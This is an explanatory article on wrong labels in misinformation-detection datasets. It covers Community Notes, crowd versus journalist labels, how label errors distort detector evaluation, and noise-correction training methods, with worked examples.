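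Agreement among contributors is hard to interpret because 91% of all notes on the matched tweets were labeled "misleading". Most tweets with two notes had the same label on both, but two notes chosen at random would agree 84% of the time. Saeed and colleagues report that Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa gave no meaningful results because so many ratings were missing. Alpha can handle missing ratings, so the dominance of a single answer may have been at least as much of a problem.

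Another early study, *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* by Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), looked at the politics of Birdwatch. According to Laprevotte, its main finding is that contributors disproportionately flag and rate content they disagree with. However, MIT Sloan, where Allen, Martel and Rand worked, reports that professional fact-checkers evaluated 57 of the tweets that contributors had flagged as misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed with the flag for 86% of them.

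Agreement from "at least one" fact-checker is a weak test. If three fact-checkers each had a 20% chance of calling a harmless tweet misleading, at least one of them would do so 49% of the time. With only 57 tweets, the 86% could easily have been 75% or 93%. Still, the result suggests that partisanship may affect which posts people choose to flag more than whether the flags are right. If a Democrat checked only Republicans and was correct every time, the labels would be accurate, but the dataset would make it look as if only Republican politicians mislead people.

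Both studies used data from 2021, when the platform still combined ratings with an earlier formula, so they are better evidence about how contributors judge posts than about the notes X shows today. In a later study, which Laprevotte cites, medical professionals checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 98% of them accurate. This evidence is more direct because it measures the notes' accuracy and not just their popularity. But vaccines have an unusually large scientific literature, and contributors may do less well when evidence is scarce or nobody has collected it yet.

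### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers submit notes written by AI. Human contributors rate these notes like any others, so the formula works as before, but the "misleading" label may now come from a program. If a researcher labels a post by the majority of its notes, as Saeed and colleagues did, three notes from the same language model would count as three independent votes, like answers from workers who copy one chatbot.

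AI can also reduce the number of ratings per note, because it produces notes faster than people read them. Suppose a note has an average r̄ of 0.50. It passes X's threshold with 40 ratings, for which it needs 0.49, but fails with 20, for which it needs 0.58. If the same raters have twice as many notes to rate, its label could change from "shown" to "not shown" even though its text and the raters' opinions are the same.

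Human raters are a useful check on AI notes, but they judge whether a note looks helpful. Raters on both political sides might approve a well-written note with a false date, since neither side has a political reason to look for the error. To find such mistakes, a researcher would have to have experts check a sample of highly rated notes for accuracy.

### Should both sides have to agree?

The main argument for requiring agreement across viewpoints is that people rate notes in a partisan way. Saeed and colleagues describe a tweet that called Biden "President In Name Only". A contributor wrote a note saying that Biden was the president and linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press. Twelve of fourteen raters called these sources unreliable. A simple majority vote would probably have rejected the note.

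The note would fare better under X's current formula. If the twelve critics shared one viewpoint, the two supporters held the other, and they all judged the note as they judged its sources, i_n would be about 0.06 under the assumptions used for notes A and B. That is well above −0.08, so the note would not count as unhelpful, but far below 0.40, so X wouldn't show it. The formula prevents a partisan group from getting a correct note labeled "not helpful", but the post is still left without a visible correction.

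The Biden case illustrates the main objection, that a correction can be true and still divide people. A simulation by Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, supports it. They created 20,000 artificial notes of known helpfulness, generated about 1.8 million ratings from 10,750 artificial raters, and ran X's code on them. The code suppressed a substantial fraction of the helpful notes, even though they had based the notes and raters on the assumptions built into the code, which should if anything have made the task easier. Real raters may behave differently, however, so the simulation doesn't show how many good notes X actually suppresses.

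The missing labels do more harm because they are spread unevenly across subjects. A note about a fake photograph of a shark on a flooded motorway can easily win approval from both sides, while an equally accurate note about election fraud may not. If a developer labels every post without a visible note as accurate, the noise is item-dependent, because false claims about elections enter the dataset as true more often than false claims about sharks.

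Agreement across viewpoints does not guarantee truth. Like a politically balanced paid crowd, it can offset partisan errors but not errors that both sides share. For example, raters on both the left and the right may think a note is wrong if it corrects a widely believed statistic.

The requirement still seems worth having for a training dataset, because a missing label usually does less damage than a wrong one. This holds only if the developer treats "Needs More Ratings" as a missing label. The labelled posts will then include too few political disputes, and fact-checkers could partly fill this gap by checking a random sample of the unshown notes on divisive subjects.

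## What wrong labels do to a detector

Wrong labels affect both the training and the testing of a detector. The effect on testing is easier to calculate.

### Random errors in the test labels

Suppose that a test set has two possible labels, that a fraction q of its labels are wrong at random, and that a detector is right about a fraction a of the items. The detector's answer matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong, so

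measured accuracy = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

If a is 0.90 and q is 0.15, this gives 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78, so a detector that is right 90% of the time scores 78%. A perfect detector would score only 85%.

The formula can also be written as q + (1 − 2q)a, so random label errors multiply any gap in accuracy between two detectors by 1 − 2q, which is 0.7 here. A second detector with a true accuracy of 86% would score 75.2%, and a real gap of 4 points would shrink to 2.8. The errors don't favour either detector, but they make it harder to tell which is better. To compensate, a researcher would need about twice as many test items (1/0.7²).

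A researcher who knows q can calculate the true accuracy, since a = (measured accuracy − q) / (1 − 2q). But the result is sensitive to q. Someone who saw the 78% and believed that 10% of the labels were wrong would calculate a true accuracy of 85% instead of 90%. The correction also assumes that the detector is no more likely to be wrong on a mislabelled item than on any other.

### A detector that makes the raters' mistakes

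That assumption often fails for crowd labels of news, because a detector trained on the same crowd's labels can learn to make the same mistakes. Here are two detectors tested on 100 items, of which 15 have the wrong label:

| | Right on the 85 correctly labelled items | Right on the 15 mislabelled items | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with unrelated errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 78% |
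| Detector that learned the raters' errors | 90% | 10% | 78% | 90% |

The test ranks the two detectors in the wrong order, and a larger test set with the same kind of label errors would only make that ranking look more certain.

Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, observed both effects, though not with fake news. In one of their datasets, experts and later a crowd labeled the part of speech of each word in a set of tweets. The crowd's majority label differed from the experts' label for 20.46% of the words. A language model trained on the crowd's labels matched the crowd on 89.3% of the test words but the experts on only 82.0%.

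If the model's mistakes had been unrelated to the crowd's, it could have matched the crowd on at most 69% of the words. To reach 89.3%, it must have reproduced the crowd's wrong answer on roughly half to two thirds of the mislabelled words.

Film reviews showed the opposite effect. Chong and colleagues added errors to 5% of the sentiment labels, and the model they selected scored 90.1% against these labels and 94.2% against the originals. The formula for random errors works well in this case, predicting 89.8% where the measured score was 90.1%.

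Wrong labels can also lead a developer to choose a worse model. Developers usually train many versions and keep the one that does best on a separate set of labelled items, the validation set. When the validation labels contained errors, Chong and colleagues picked the tenth best of 40 versions for the film reviews, which was right 94.2% of the time. With clean validation labels, they picked a version that was right 95.8% of the time.

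### Rechecking the labels of fact-checking benchmarks

Some researchers have corrected the test labels of fact-checking datasets and scored the same models again. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. Each item pairs a statement with a document, and the label records whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every item, and the researchers examined 344 items where a model gave a well-argued answer that contradicted the label. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of all items) and 159 ambiguous items (9.1%).

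After the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous items removed, all nine models scored higher and some changed rank. The scores below are macro F1, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
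| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, scored slightly higher than OpenAI's much larger o1 on the original labels but four points lower on the cleaned ones. Seo and colleagues conclude that wrong and ambiguous labels can substantially change how models rank.

They can, but part of this change may come from how the errors were found. The researchers manually checked an item only if a large language model had contradicted its label, so models that reason similarly were bound to do badly on the items that failed the check. On the ambiguous items, o1 scored 9.4, while random guessing would score about 50. Removing those items therefore helps o1 more than MiniCheck. Seo and colleagues left the four judging models out of the ranking, but two of them came from OpenAI, as did o1. Because of this problem, Chong and colleagues advise against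 using model-cleaned data to compare model families. Checking a random sample of all the items by hand would be fairer.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, used a similar procedure on four datasets, including the fact-verification dataset VitaminC. The combined answer of several language models differed from the label on 28 of 160 VitaminC items. Two experts, who saw neither the label nor the models' answer, decided that the label was wrong for 13 of the 28. Label error rates in the four datasets ranged from 6% to 21%, and correcting the labels raised reported performance by up to 15%. But the experts rechecked only the items where the models' combined answer differed from the label, so the corrections could raise that answer's score but not lower it. Wrong labels that matched the combined answer stayed in the data.

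Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, treat gaps between models' scores of less than about five points as within the noise. When two people relabelled a sample of the models' errors, Cohen's kappa was only 0.55. On climate claims from social media, a language model called Longformer scored 61.8% and a simple method based on word counts scored 60.2%, so the two are tied by this rule.

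Five points is only a rule of thumb. When 5% of the labels in a two-label dataset are wrong, the measured gap between two detectors can be off by as much as ten points. This happens if one detector is right on every mislabelled item and the other is wrong on all of them. If the errors are random, the true gap is larger than the measured one, so dismissing small gaps would hide real differences.

### Training on a crowd or on journalists

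To find out whether crowd labels are good enough to train on, Buntain and Golbeck trained one detector on CREDBANK's crowd ratings and another on the journalists' verdicts in PHEME. They tested both on Twitter threads about political stories that BuzzFeed's journalists had fact-checked in 2016.

The detectors did not read the stories. Buntain and Golbeck described each thread by 45 features of four kinds:

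- structure, such as the number of tweets and the depth of the replies
- users, such as the age of their accounts and their number of followers
- content, such as question marks, smiling emoticons and expressions of disagreement
- changes over time, such as how quickly the number of tweets grew

They then repeatedly removed the least useful feature until accuracy began to fall, which left twelve features for CREDBANK and seven for PHEME.

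The labels meant different things in each dataset. CREDBANK's "inaccurate" events were those with the lowest mean ratings (below 1.467 on a scale from −2 to 2), though raters had mostly thought them accurate. After Buntain and Golbeck dropped threads without reactions, 115 accurate and 95 inaccurate threads remained. PHEME had 159 true threads, 68 false ones and 103 that the journalists could not verify. The BuzzFeed test set had 15 "mostly true" threads and 20 "mostly false" ones.

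| Training data | Accuracy on its own dataset | Accuracy on BuzzFeed stories | True thread ranked above false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDBANK (crowd) | 70.28% | 65.29% | 73.80% |
| PHEME (journalists) | 66.93% | 34.14% | 36.52% |
| Both together | – | 51.00% | 53.14% |

The last column is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen true thread above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50%.

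The test set is too small to support much confidence in Buntain and Golbeck's conclusion that models trained on crowd workers' labels outperform those trained on journalists' labels. An accuracy of 65.29% is about 23 threads out of 35, only three more than a detector would get by calling every thread false. Coin tosses would land at least this far from half, in either direction, about 9% of the time. None of the three detectors' answers had a statistically significant relation to the correct labels. The threads also seem to come from only about twenty headlines, since the researchers took the ten most shared stories from each political side and kept up to three threads for each.

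The PHEME detector's accuracy was oddly far below chance. Reversing all its answers would have made it right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the crowd-trained CREDBANK detector. Bad luck is one possible reason. Another is that the PHEME detector relied partly on how many tweets expressed disagreement, which people had marked by hand in PHEME but software had to estimate for the BuzzFeed threads. The CREDBANK detector did not use this feature.

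Buntain and Golbeck's explanation is that people share stories they find believable, and the crowd had also rated believability. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, other differences between the two training sets could explain the results too. One crowd-trained detector did better than one journalist-trained detector on a few stories, but the experiment can't show that the crowd's labels were the reason. Buntain and Golbeck propose a better test, in which the crowd and journalists label the same threads.

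### Why human errors do more damage than random ones

A detector can learn well from labels with many random errors. Suppose the training data includes 200 false posts with a copied newspaper logo. If random errors flip 15% of the labels, about 170 of these posts are still labeled false, so the detector learns to associate the logo with false posts. But if the logo convinces most raters, a majority vote will label most of the 200 posts true, and the detector will learn to associate the logo with true posts.

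Chong and colleagues tested this difference by creating realistic errors from disagreements between people who had labelled the same data. They did this in three ways:

- They replaced randomly chosen final labels with an answer from someone who had disagreed.
- They picked one rater, used all of that person's dissenting answers, and then moved on to another rater until they had enough errors.
- They used the crowd's majority answer wherever it differed from the experts'.

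A language model trained on the tweets with up to 20% of the labels wrong stayed highly accurate against the correct labels when the errors were random or class-dependent. With the more challenging human errors, its accuracy against the correct labels fell steadily as errors increased. Its accuracy against equally faulty test labels appeared to rise, so a developer without expert labels would have thought the model was improving.

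Chong and colleagues attribute this to human errors being related to the text. Random errors stand out because the model assigns them a very low probability, which gives them a high loss. The losses on human errors overlap much more with those on correct labels, so the two are hard to tell apart.

*Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (Agro and Aldarmaki, 2023) reports large losses in accuracy when automatic rules had labelled news texts by topic. The rule for the topic "Africa" looked for the names of African countries and their capitals, so its errors depended on the wording of the text. In Hausa, where half of the labels were wrong, accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 82.7% for the same model trained on clean labels. In Yorùbá, where a third of the labels were wrong, it was 64.7%, compared with 76.2%.

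The difference between human and random errors isn't always large. In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained models to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. They compared real errors with simulated ones that were about as frequent for each type of name. The F1 score with clean labels was 94.0.

| Source of the labels | Share of errors, real | F1 score, real errors | Share of errors, simulated | F1 score, simulated errors |
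|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 5.9% | 93.7 |
| Majority vote of a crowd | 36.6% | 70.5 | 41.3% | 72.4 |
| Automatic rules and word lists | 40.4% | 65.9 | 41.2% | 63.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 47.2% | 68.6 |

The few errors in the experts' labels lowered the detector's score by 4.2 points, while a similar number of simulated errors had almost no effect. For the crowd's labels, the effects of real and simulated errors differed by only about two points, although the simulated labels contained more errors. For labels from automatic rules, the simulated errors lowered the score more than the real ones did.

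None of these experiments is about truth, so their results may not fully apply to fake news. Crowd errors should do the most damage when they are linked to features that a detector can learn, such as a logo, an official tone or a politician's name. If raters accept a false statistic because they half remember it, nothing in the text may distinguish it from a true one, and the error may then affect the detector like random noise.

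A direct test would be to train the same detector twice on the same news items, once with crowd labels and once with expert labels, and then score both versions against expert labels on new items. The 207 articles that Allen and colleagues used have both kinds of label but are far too few to train a modern detector. The rechecked benchmarks are closer to the subject, but they mainly show how errors affect test scores, and their labels mark whether a text supports a statement, not whether the statement is true.

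### Labels inherited from an event or a publisher

Developers can avoid labelling every item by giving a whole group the same label, for example by copying a CREDBANK event's rating to its tweets. A detector can then score well by recognising the group. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (2022) tested detectors on posts about events seen in training and on posts about new events. On Twitter15, which labels whole events, the best detector's accuracy was 89.2% for seen events and 42.8% for new ones. On PHEME, which labels individual posts, the best accuracy fell less, from 69.2% to 43.4%.

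Labelling tweets by publisher takes even less work. A team in Mannheim listed 65 Twitter accounts known for fake news and 46 trustworthy ones, then gave every tweet its account's label. Those 111 decisions produced 401,414 labelled tweets, 110,787 of them marked as fake. When the team inspected a sample of the tweets labelled fake, actual fake news was the smallest group, behind real news and tweets that weren't news.

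The detectors trained on these labels nevertheless did well. The test set was 116 tweets that PolitiFact identified as fake and the 116 most similar tweets from the trustworthy accounts. The best F1 score was 0.77 when detectors used only the tweet and 0.90 when they also used information about the account. Detectors trained on the hand-labelled tweets scored about the same.

One reason may be that some of the errors cancel out. If eight trustworthy accounts and two untrustworthy ones report the same real event, 80% of the resulting tweets carry the right label, and the detector can learn from the majority.

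However, the 0.90 is probably too favourable, and the 0.77 is a better guide. The researchers removed the 116 trustworthy tweets from the training data but left in other tweets from the same accounts. A detector that uses account information could therefore classify the trustworthy tweets by account rather than by content. These tweets also count as true only because of who posted them, so half of the test labels have the same weakness as the training labels.

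In 2023, Park, Mergerson and colleagues, in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, measured how often a publisher's label fits its articles. They drew 1,000 articles from February 2018, with equal numbers from left-leaning and right-leaning publishers and from publishers that the rating company NewsGuard considered credible or not. Two doctoral students in journalism, one of them a former fact-checker, labelled the articles individually. They left out articles that were politically neutral, unverifiable or not about American politics, which left 706. For 662 of these, the publisher also had a clear political leaning:

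| | Article false or partly false | Article mostly true |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher not credible | 118 | 250 |
| Publisher credible | 72 | 222 |

The two labels matched for 340 articles, or 51%, which Park and colleagues compare to flipping a coin. Cohen's kappa is 0.07. Articles from publishers without a credible rating were false or partly false 32% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. (Publishers' political leanings were much more reliable and matched those of their articles 95% of the time.)

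Individual publishers varied a lot. News Busters had a good rating, but 32 of its 79 articles were false or partly false, compared with only 12 of 76 at Bipartisan Report, which had a poor rating.

The 51% would probably be higher for news in general. The neutral articles that Park and colleagues removed may well have been more accurate than average, particularly those from credible publishers. The 662 also exclude the 44 articles from CNN and NPR, all of which were mostly true. Of the 190 articles in the "false" column, only 21 were mostly false, and the other 169 mixed true and false claims.

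These choices also help explain why publisher labels worked better in the Mannheim test. That test compared fake stories that PolitiFact had singled out with tweets from trustworthy accounts, and the two groups may differ in style as well as accuracy. Park and colleagues compared articles from mostly partisan publishers, where a true article and a misleading one may have the same tone and even the same author, so a publisher's reputation is little help in telling them apart.

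Park and colleagues also trained a detector on the article labels, using features such as punctuation, emotional words and references to political groups. It was right 74.5% of the time, while an earlier detector with the same features and method had reached 87.85% on publisher labels. The earlier detector could learn from a much larger collection of articles, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. But its higher score is weak evidence that it could recognise false articles. A detector that matched the publisher's label 87.85% of the time, and had no other information about the 662 articles, would match the article labels only about 51% of the time.

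The 74.5% accuracy is less impressive than Park and colleagues suggest. They compare it with 58.9% for a detector that always gives the more common answer, but that figure seems to come from a table that swaps the numbers of true and false right-leaning articles. Of the 706 articles, 516 were mostly true, so a detector that called every article true would be right 73.1% of the time.

The same calculation casts doubt on their evidence of political bias. Their detector was right about 81.5% of left-leaning articles and 65.9% of right-leaning ones. Calling every article true would give 80.3% and 64.0%, so nearly all of the gap between left and right comes from the share of articles on each side that were true.

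## Correcting wrong labels during training

A developer who has a few thousand expert labels and many more doubtful ones can use training methods that drop, change or give less weight to individual labels, instead of accepting or rejecting all the doubtful ones. Unlike weighting by rater, these methods mostly use a model's predictions to assess each label, so they also work when the dataset keeps only one label per item. But the model was usually trained on the same doubtful labels and may have learned their mistakes.

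### Turning readers' reports into labels

WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that also carries news, lets readers report a suspicious article and explain what is wrong with it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, used these reports to build a system called WeFEND. Their articles dated from March to October 2018:

| | Articles | Reports per article |
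|---|---|---|
| Training set with expert labels | 1,220 fake, 1,220 real | 1.54 |
| Test set with expert labels | 870 fake, 870 real | 1.75 |
| No expert label | 22,981 | 1.36 |

Readers had reported the real articles too, so a report alone is little evidence that an article is fake. WeFEND therefore uses the text of the reports. Its first part, the annotator, takes an article's reports as input, but not the article itself. It converts each report into a list of numbers, averages the lists and outputs the probability that the article is fake. After training on the 2,440 expert labels, it labels the other 22,981 articles. Researchers call such cheap, error-prone labels *weak labels*.

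Readers' reports have an advantage over headlines because the news changes. A detector trained on headlines was right about 90% of the time on articles from the same months, but only about 70% of the time on later ones. The annotator, which uses reports, did about equally well on both sets of articles, presumably because readers use similar words to expose fake stories on any topic, such as "the police have denied this".

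The second part, the selector, decides which weak labels to keep. It goes through the articles in bags of 100. For each article, it uses the annotator's probability, the detector's probability, the weak label and the article's similarity to those already kept, along with the averages for the articles kept so far. After each bag, WeFEND retrains the detector on the kept articles and measures its accuracy on a separate set with expert labels. The change in accuracy is the selector's reward, so if accuracy rises from 80.0% to 80.6%, the selector becomes more likely to make similar choices.

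This reward is a rough signal because each bag gets a single number. If a bag has 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, that number doesn't show which articles helped. If the separate set was the 20% of training articles that Wang and colleagues reserved for validation, a gain of 0.6 points amounts to three articles.

| Detector trained on | Accuracy | Fake stories detected | Real stories called fake |
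|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 74.7% | 58.0% | 8.7% |
| Expert labels and all weak labels | 80.7% | 75.1% | 13.7% |
| Expert labels and selected weak labels | 82.4% | 75.1% | 10.2% |

Most of the improvement came from adding the weak labels, including the wrong ones. The selector prevented about 30 false alarms among the 870 real stories, but it didn't help the detector find more fake ones.

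Averaging reports can't have removed many of the readers' mistakes. If every unlabelled article had at least one report, an average of 1.36 reports per article means that at least 64% had exactly one, so most weak labels depend on one person's comment. The experts, who were WeChat staff, also judged only the headlines, so the 82.4% measures agreement with their opinions of the headlines.

### A teacher and a student

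In *Label Noise-Resistant Mean Teaching for Weakly Supervised Fake News Detection*, Xie, Liu and Zha (2022) tried to correct doubtful labels instead of discarding them. The public WeChat data didn't match the version used for WeFEND, so they drew five random samples from it and averaged the results. Each sample had 2,440 articles for training, 1,000 for validation, 1,740 for testing and 22,981 treated as unlabelled.

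Their method starts with a model that reads an article, its reports, and 47 numbers describing the emotions in each text. Trained only on the expert labels, the model was right 78.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% without the emotion numbers. It then gives each unlabelled article a soft label, such as "70% fake".

Neither team states how many weak labels were wrong, but the test results allow a rough estimate. Xie and colleagues' first model correctly classified 67.7% of fake articles and 89.7% of real ones. If it did as well on the unlabelled articles and half of those were fake, 21% of its labels would be wrong. If only a fifth were fake, 15% of all its labels would be wrong, but 38% of its "fake" labels would be wrong because there would be many more real articles to mislabel.

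Xie and colleagues then make two copies of the model, called the teacher and the student, and run through the data fifteen times. Each run works like this:

1. The teacher gives every unlabelled article a new soft label.
2. The student's labels slightly adjust the teacher's.
3. The student trains on the expert labels and the adjusted labels, with less weight on doubtful ones.
4. After each of the student's updates, every number inside the teacher becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the student's.

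The teacher is therefore a slowly changing average of past versions of the student. If the student stopped changing, the teacher would take about 700 updates to move halfway towards it, so a label that misleads the student for a few updates barely affects the teacher.

The adjustment in step 2, called label propagation, depends on how well the two models' labels match. Suppose both models call 400 of 1,000 articles fake and 500 real, the student alone calls 60 fake, and the teacher alone calls 40 fake. For each pairing of a student label with a teacher label, the method divides the number of articles that received both labels by the number that received at least one. For "fake" from both models, that is 400 / 500 = 0.80. For "fake" from the student and "real" from the teacher, it is 60 / 960 = 0.06. Scaled to add up to 1, these become 0.93 and 0.07, so a "fake" from the student counts as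 93% fake. By the same calculation, a "real" from the student counts as 5% fake.

Now take an article that the teacher rates 60% fake and the student 30%. The student's rating translates to 0.30 × 0.93 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 31%. The new label is nine parts teacher and one part student:

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 31% ≈ 57%

To find doubtful labels, each of the two models compares the article with its average "fake" article and its average "real" one. If their comparisons differ by a distance u, the label gets a weight of e^(−u). The weight is 1 when u is 0 and about 0.61 when u is 0.5.

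| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First model, expert labels only | 78.7% |
| With teacher and student | 79.5% |
| With label propagation added | 80.8% |
| With less weight on doubtful labels added | 82.6% |

Repairing and weighting the labels therefore accounts for 3.1 of the 3.9 points gained. Xie and colleagues didn't test the weighting without label propagation, so its separate effect is unknown. WeFEND reached 79.9% on the same samples, but the comparison is uneven because its detector uses only the headline and can classify an article before anyone reports it, whereas the teacher and student also use the reports.

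Agreement between the two models is weak evidence that a label is correct, because they start as copies and the teacher is built from earlier versions of the student. If readers keep reporting a true story with convincing but mistaken explanations, both models will probably classify it as fake, and the wrong label will get full weight.

### Fact-checks that users post in replies

In *CrowdChecked*, Hardalov, Chernyavskiy and colleagues (2022) used a different crowd signal. They collected tweets that someone had answered with a link to a Snopes article between October 2017 and October 2021, and had 332,660 tweet-article pairs after cleaning. The task is to find the fact-check that covers a tweet's claim, not to decide whether the tweet is true.

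Users often post a link that doesn't fit the tweet they are replying to. The link may address an earlier tweet in the conversation, or no claim in the conversation at all. Hardalov and colleagues estimate that only about 15% to 27% of the tweet-link pairs are real matches, depending on the method and on which tweet they count. They used two automatic rules to pick out likely matches.

The first rule counts shared words, ignoring endings and common words such as "the". "Mayor bans cats from buses" and "Did the mayor ban cats?" share three of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.75. The rule averages this score over the article's title and subtitle. The second rule compares meanings with a language model trained on 999 hand-checked pairs.

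Three people checked 150 examples from different levels of word similarity. Combining their results with the number of pairs at each level gives an estimate of the noise:

| Rule | Pairs kept | Estimated share wrong | Estimated share of real matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words, above 0.3 | 27,387 | 16% | 31% |
| Similar meaning, above 0.5 | 48,845 | 20% | 44% |

These estimates are rough, since each level had only about fifteen examples. Both rules discard more than half of the real matches, and the word rule mainly discards tweets that phrase a claim differently from Snopes.

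The strictest selections by similarity of meaning were not the most useful for training. About 95% of the pairs with a similarity above 0.7 were correct, but a model trained on these 11,734 pairs did no better than one trained on the 999 hand-checked pairs. Hardalov and colleagues suggest that the new model learned little from these pairs because a similar model had selected them, which made them easy.

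To deal with the remaining errors, they used *self-adaptive training*, which gradually replaces a label with the model's own prediction. Each pair starts with a label of 1, meaning a match. After some initial training, each round updates it:

new label = 0.9 × old label + 0.1 × prediction

If the model keeps predicting 0.2 for a pair, the label falls to 0.92 after one round and 0.48 after ten, and the pair's influence on training falls with it. Hardalov and colleagues then multiplied this influence by the label a second time, which reduces it to 0.23 after ten rounds.

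They tested the model on 202 other tweets. A tweet with one correct article scores 100 if the model ranks that article first, 50 if second and so on, or 0 if it isn't in the top five.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| 999 hand-checked pairs | 79.2 |
| Pairs chosen by shared words | 80.8 |
| Both, mixed together | 82.3 |
| With changes to how training groups the examples | 82.6 |
| With self-adaptive training added | 83.6 |
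| With the second weighting added | 84.3 |

The two noise corrections added 1.7 points, equivalent to moving the right article from outside the top five to first place for three or four tweets. They added only 0.3 points on the 199 development tweets. A separate program that re-ranks the results raised the test score to 89.7, so noise correction contributed little to the final system's lead over the previous best of 88.2.

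### Trusting low-loss items

The simplest general method is to train only on items with a low loss, which means that the model gives their recorded label a high probability. Here are four invented headlines, of which only the third has the wrong label:

| Headline | Recorded label | Model's probability for that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aliens cancel Christmas" | False | 95% | 0.05 |
| "Council approves new bridge" | True | 90% | 0.11 |
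| "Vaccine turns nurse magnetic" | True | 10% | 2.30 |
| "Emu delays morning train" | True | 20% | 1.61 |

A developer who keeps only the half of the training examples with the lowest loss removes the nurse story, which is wrongly labeled, but also removes the emu story, which is true.

Low-loss selection assumes that models learn patterns shared by many items before they memorise exceptions, and that wrong labels are exceptions. This is reasonable when errors are random. But if most stories with a copied newspaper logo have the same wrong label, the model learns to associate the logo with that label, and the few correct labels get a high loss.

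Selection can also reinforce the model's early mistakes, because those mistakes determine which items it trains on next. Co-teaching is meant to limit this by training two models, each of which selects low-loss items for the other to train on.

Yuan, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Weed Out, Then Harvest*, describe the problem as a vicious cycle and report results for low-loss selection on three text datasets. With 20% of the labels wrong, 80% to 82% of the items it kept had correct labels. With 40% wrong, 59% to 61% did. Picking items at random would give 80% and 60%, so low-loss selection had almost no benefit.

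Yuan and colleagues' result seems too poor to be typical. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), Pickler, Kamassury and Silva ranked photos by their loss and found 91% of the wrong labels when 20% of all labels were wrong at random. Yuan and colleagues may have measured the loss after their model had memorised many of the wrong labels.

The Delora method separates the selection of correctly labeled items from training. It adds two small sets of parameters to a language model and trains one set to capture what the model learns early and the other to capture what it learns late. If the first set fits an item's label better, the label counts as correct. GPT-4o, a large language model OpenAI released in 2024, relabels the rest.

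Delora's final classifier was right 95.0% of the time on film reviews with 40% item-dependent noise, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training, 91.5% for GPT-4o alone and 97.0% for training on clean labels. Relabelling from the text should work less well for fake news, because a headline often doesn't show whether the event happened, whereas a review's wording usually shows whether the writer liked the film.

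### Correcting the loss with flip probabilities

Another method keeps every item and allows for the chance that its label is wrong. It needs the transition matrix, the table of error rates for class-dependent noise. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (Shu, Awadallah and colleagues, 2019) cites work by Patrini and others that estimates this table without any clean labels. A developer could also estimate it by having experts check a sample of the labels.

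Suppose that 30% of false stories carry the label "true" and 5% of true stories carry the label "false". The model gives the magnetic nurse a 90% chance of being false. The chance that its *recorded* label is "true" is then

0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.365

Calculating the loss from 0.365 instead of 0.10 reduces it from 2.30 to 1.01, so the wrong label has less influence on the model's answer. The emu's loss also falls, from 1.61 to 0.84, but its label stays in the training data.

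The table assigns every false story the same chance of being labeled true. If invented quotations from a senator fool 60% of raters, majorities of eleven independent raters would mark about 75% of them true. The model would fit these labels best by giving each quotation a 31% chance of being false, because 0.31 × 0.30 + 0.69 × 0.95 is about 0.75. Without the correction, that chance would be 25%, so even a table that is accurate for the whole dataset hardly helps with these items.

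### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (2019) presents a method that searches for wrong labels directly. Pickler and colleagues explain that the developer usually divides the data into parts and gets predictions for each part from a model trained on the others, so that the model can't have memorised the labels of the items it is predicting.

Each label then gets a threshold, which is the average probability the model gives that label on items already carrying it. Suppose the thresholds are 70% for "true" and 75% for "false". The model gives the nurse story, recorded as true, a 90% chance of being false. That is above 75%, so the method counts the story as probably false. It does the same with the emu story, at 80%. A story rated 60% false and 40% true would fall below both thresholds, so the method wouldn't count it as either.

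These counts are used to estimate the number of wrong labels. If 1,000 headlines are labelled "true", and 600 count as probably true, 150 as probably false and 250 as neither, the estimated error rate is 150 / 750, or 20%. Applied to all 1,000 headlines, that rate gives an estimated 200 wrong labels. One version of the method then removes the 200 headlines whose recorded label has the lowest probability.

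Confident learning also assumes class-dependent noise, and it can flag correct labels instead of wrong ones when many annotators make the same mistake. If 75% of the senator's invented quotations are labeled "true", the model will tend to give each of them about a 75% chance of being true. That is above the 70% threshold, so the method would flag the 25% correctly labeled "false" and keep the wrong labels.

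*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) argues that these methods are designed for a limited number of wrong labels and are poorly suited to inexact ones. The same should apply to a half-true claim in a dataset that allows only "true" and "false", since neither label would be right.

### Deleting true but unusual stories

The emu story has a high loss because it resembles false stories. Mao, Peng and Gu (2026) point out in *Holistic Reliability Propagation* that a model can be confidently wrong about a difficult item whose label is correct. A single score can't distinguish such an item from a mislabeled one.

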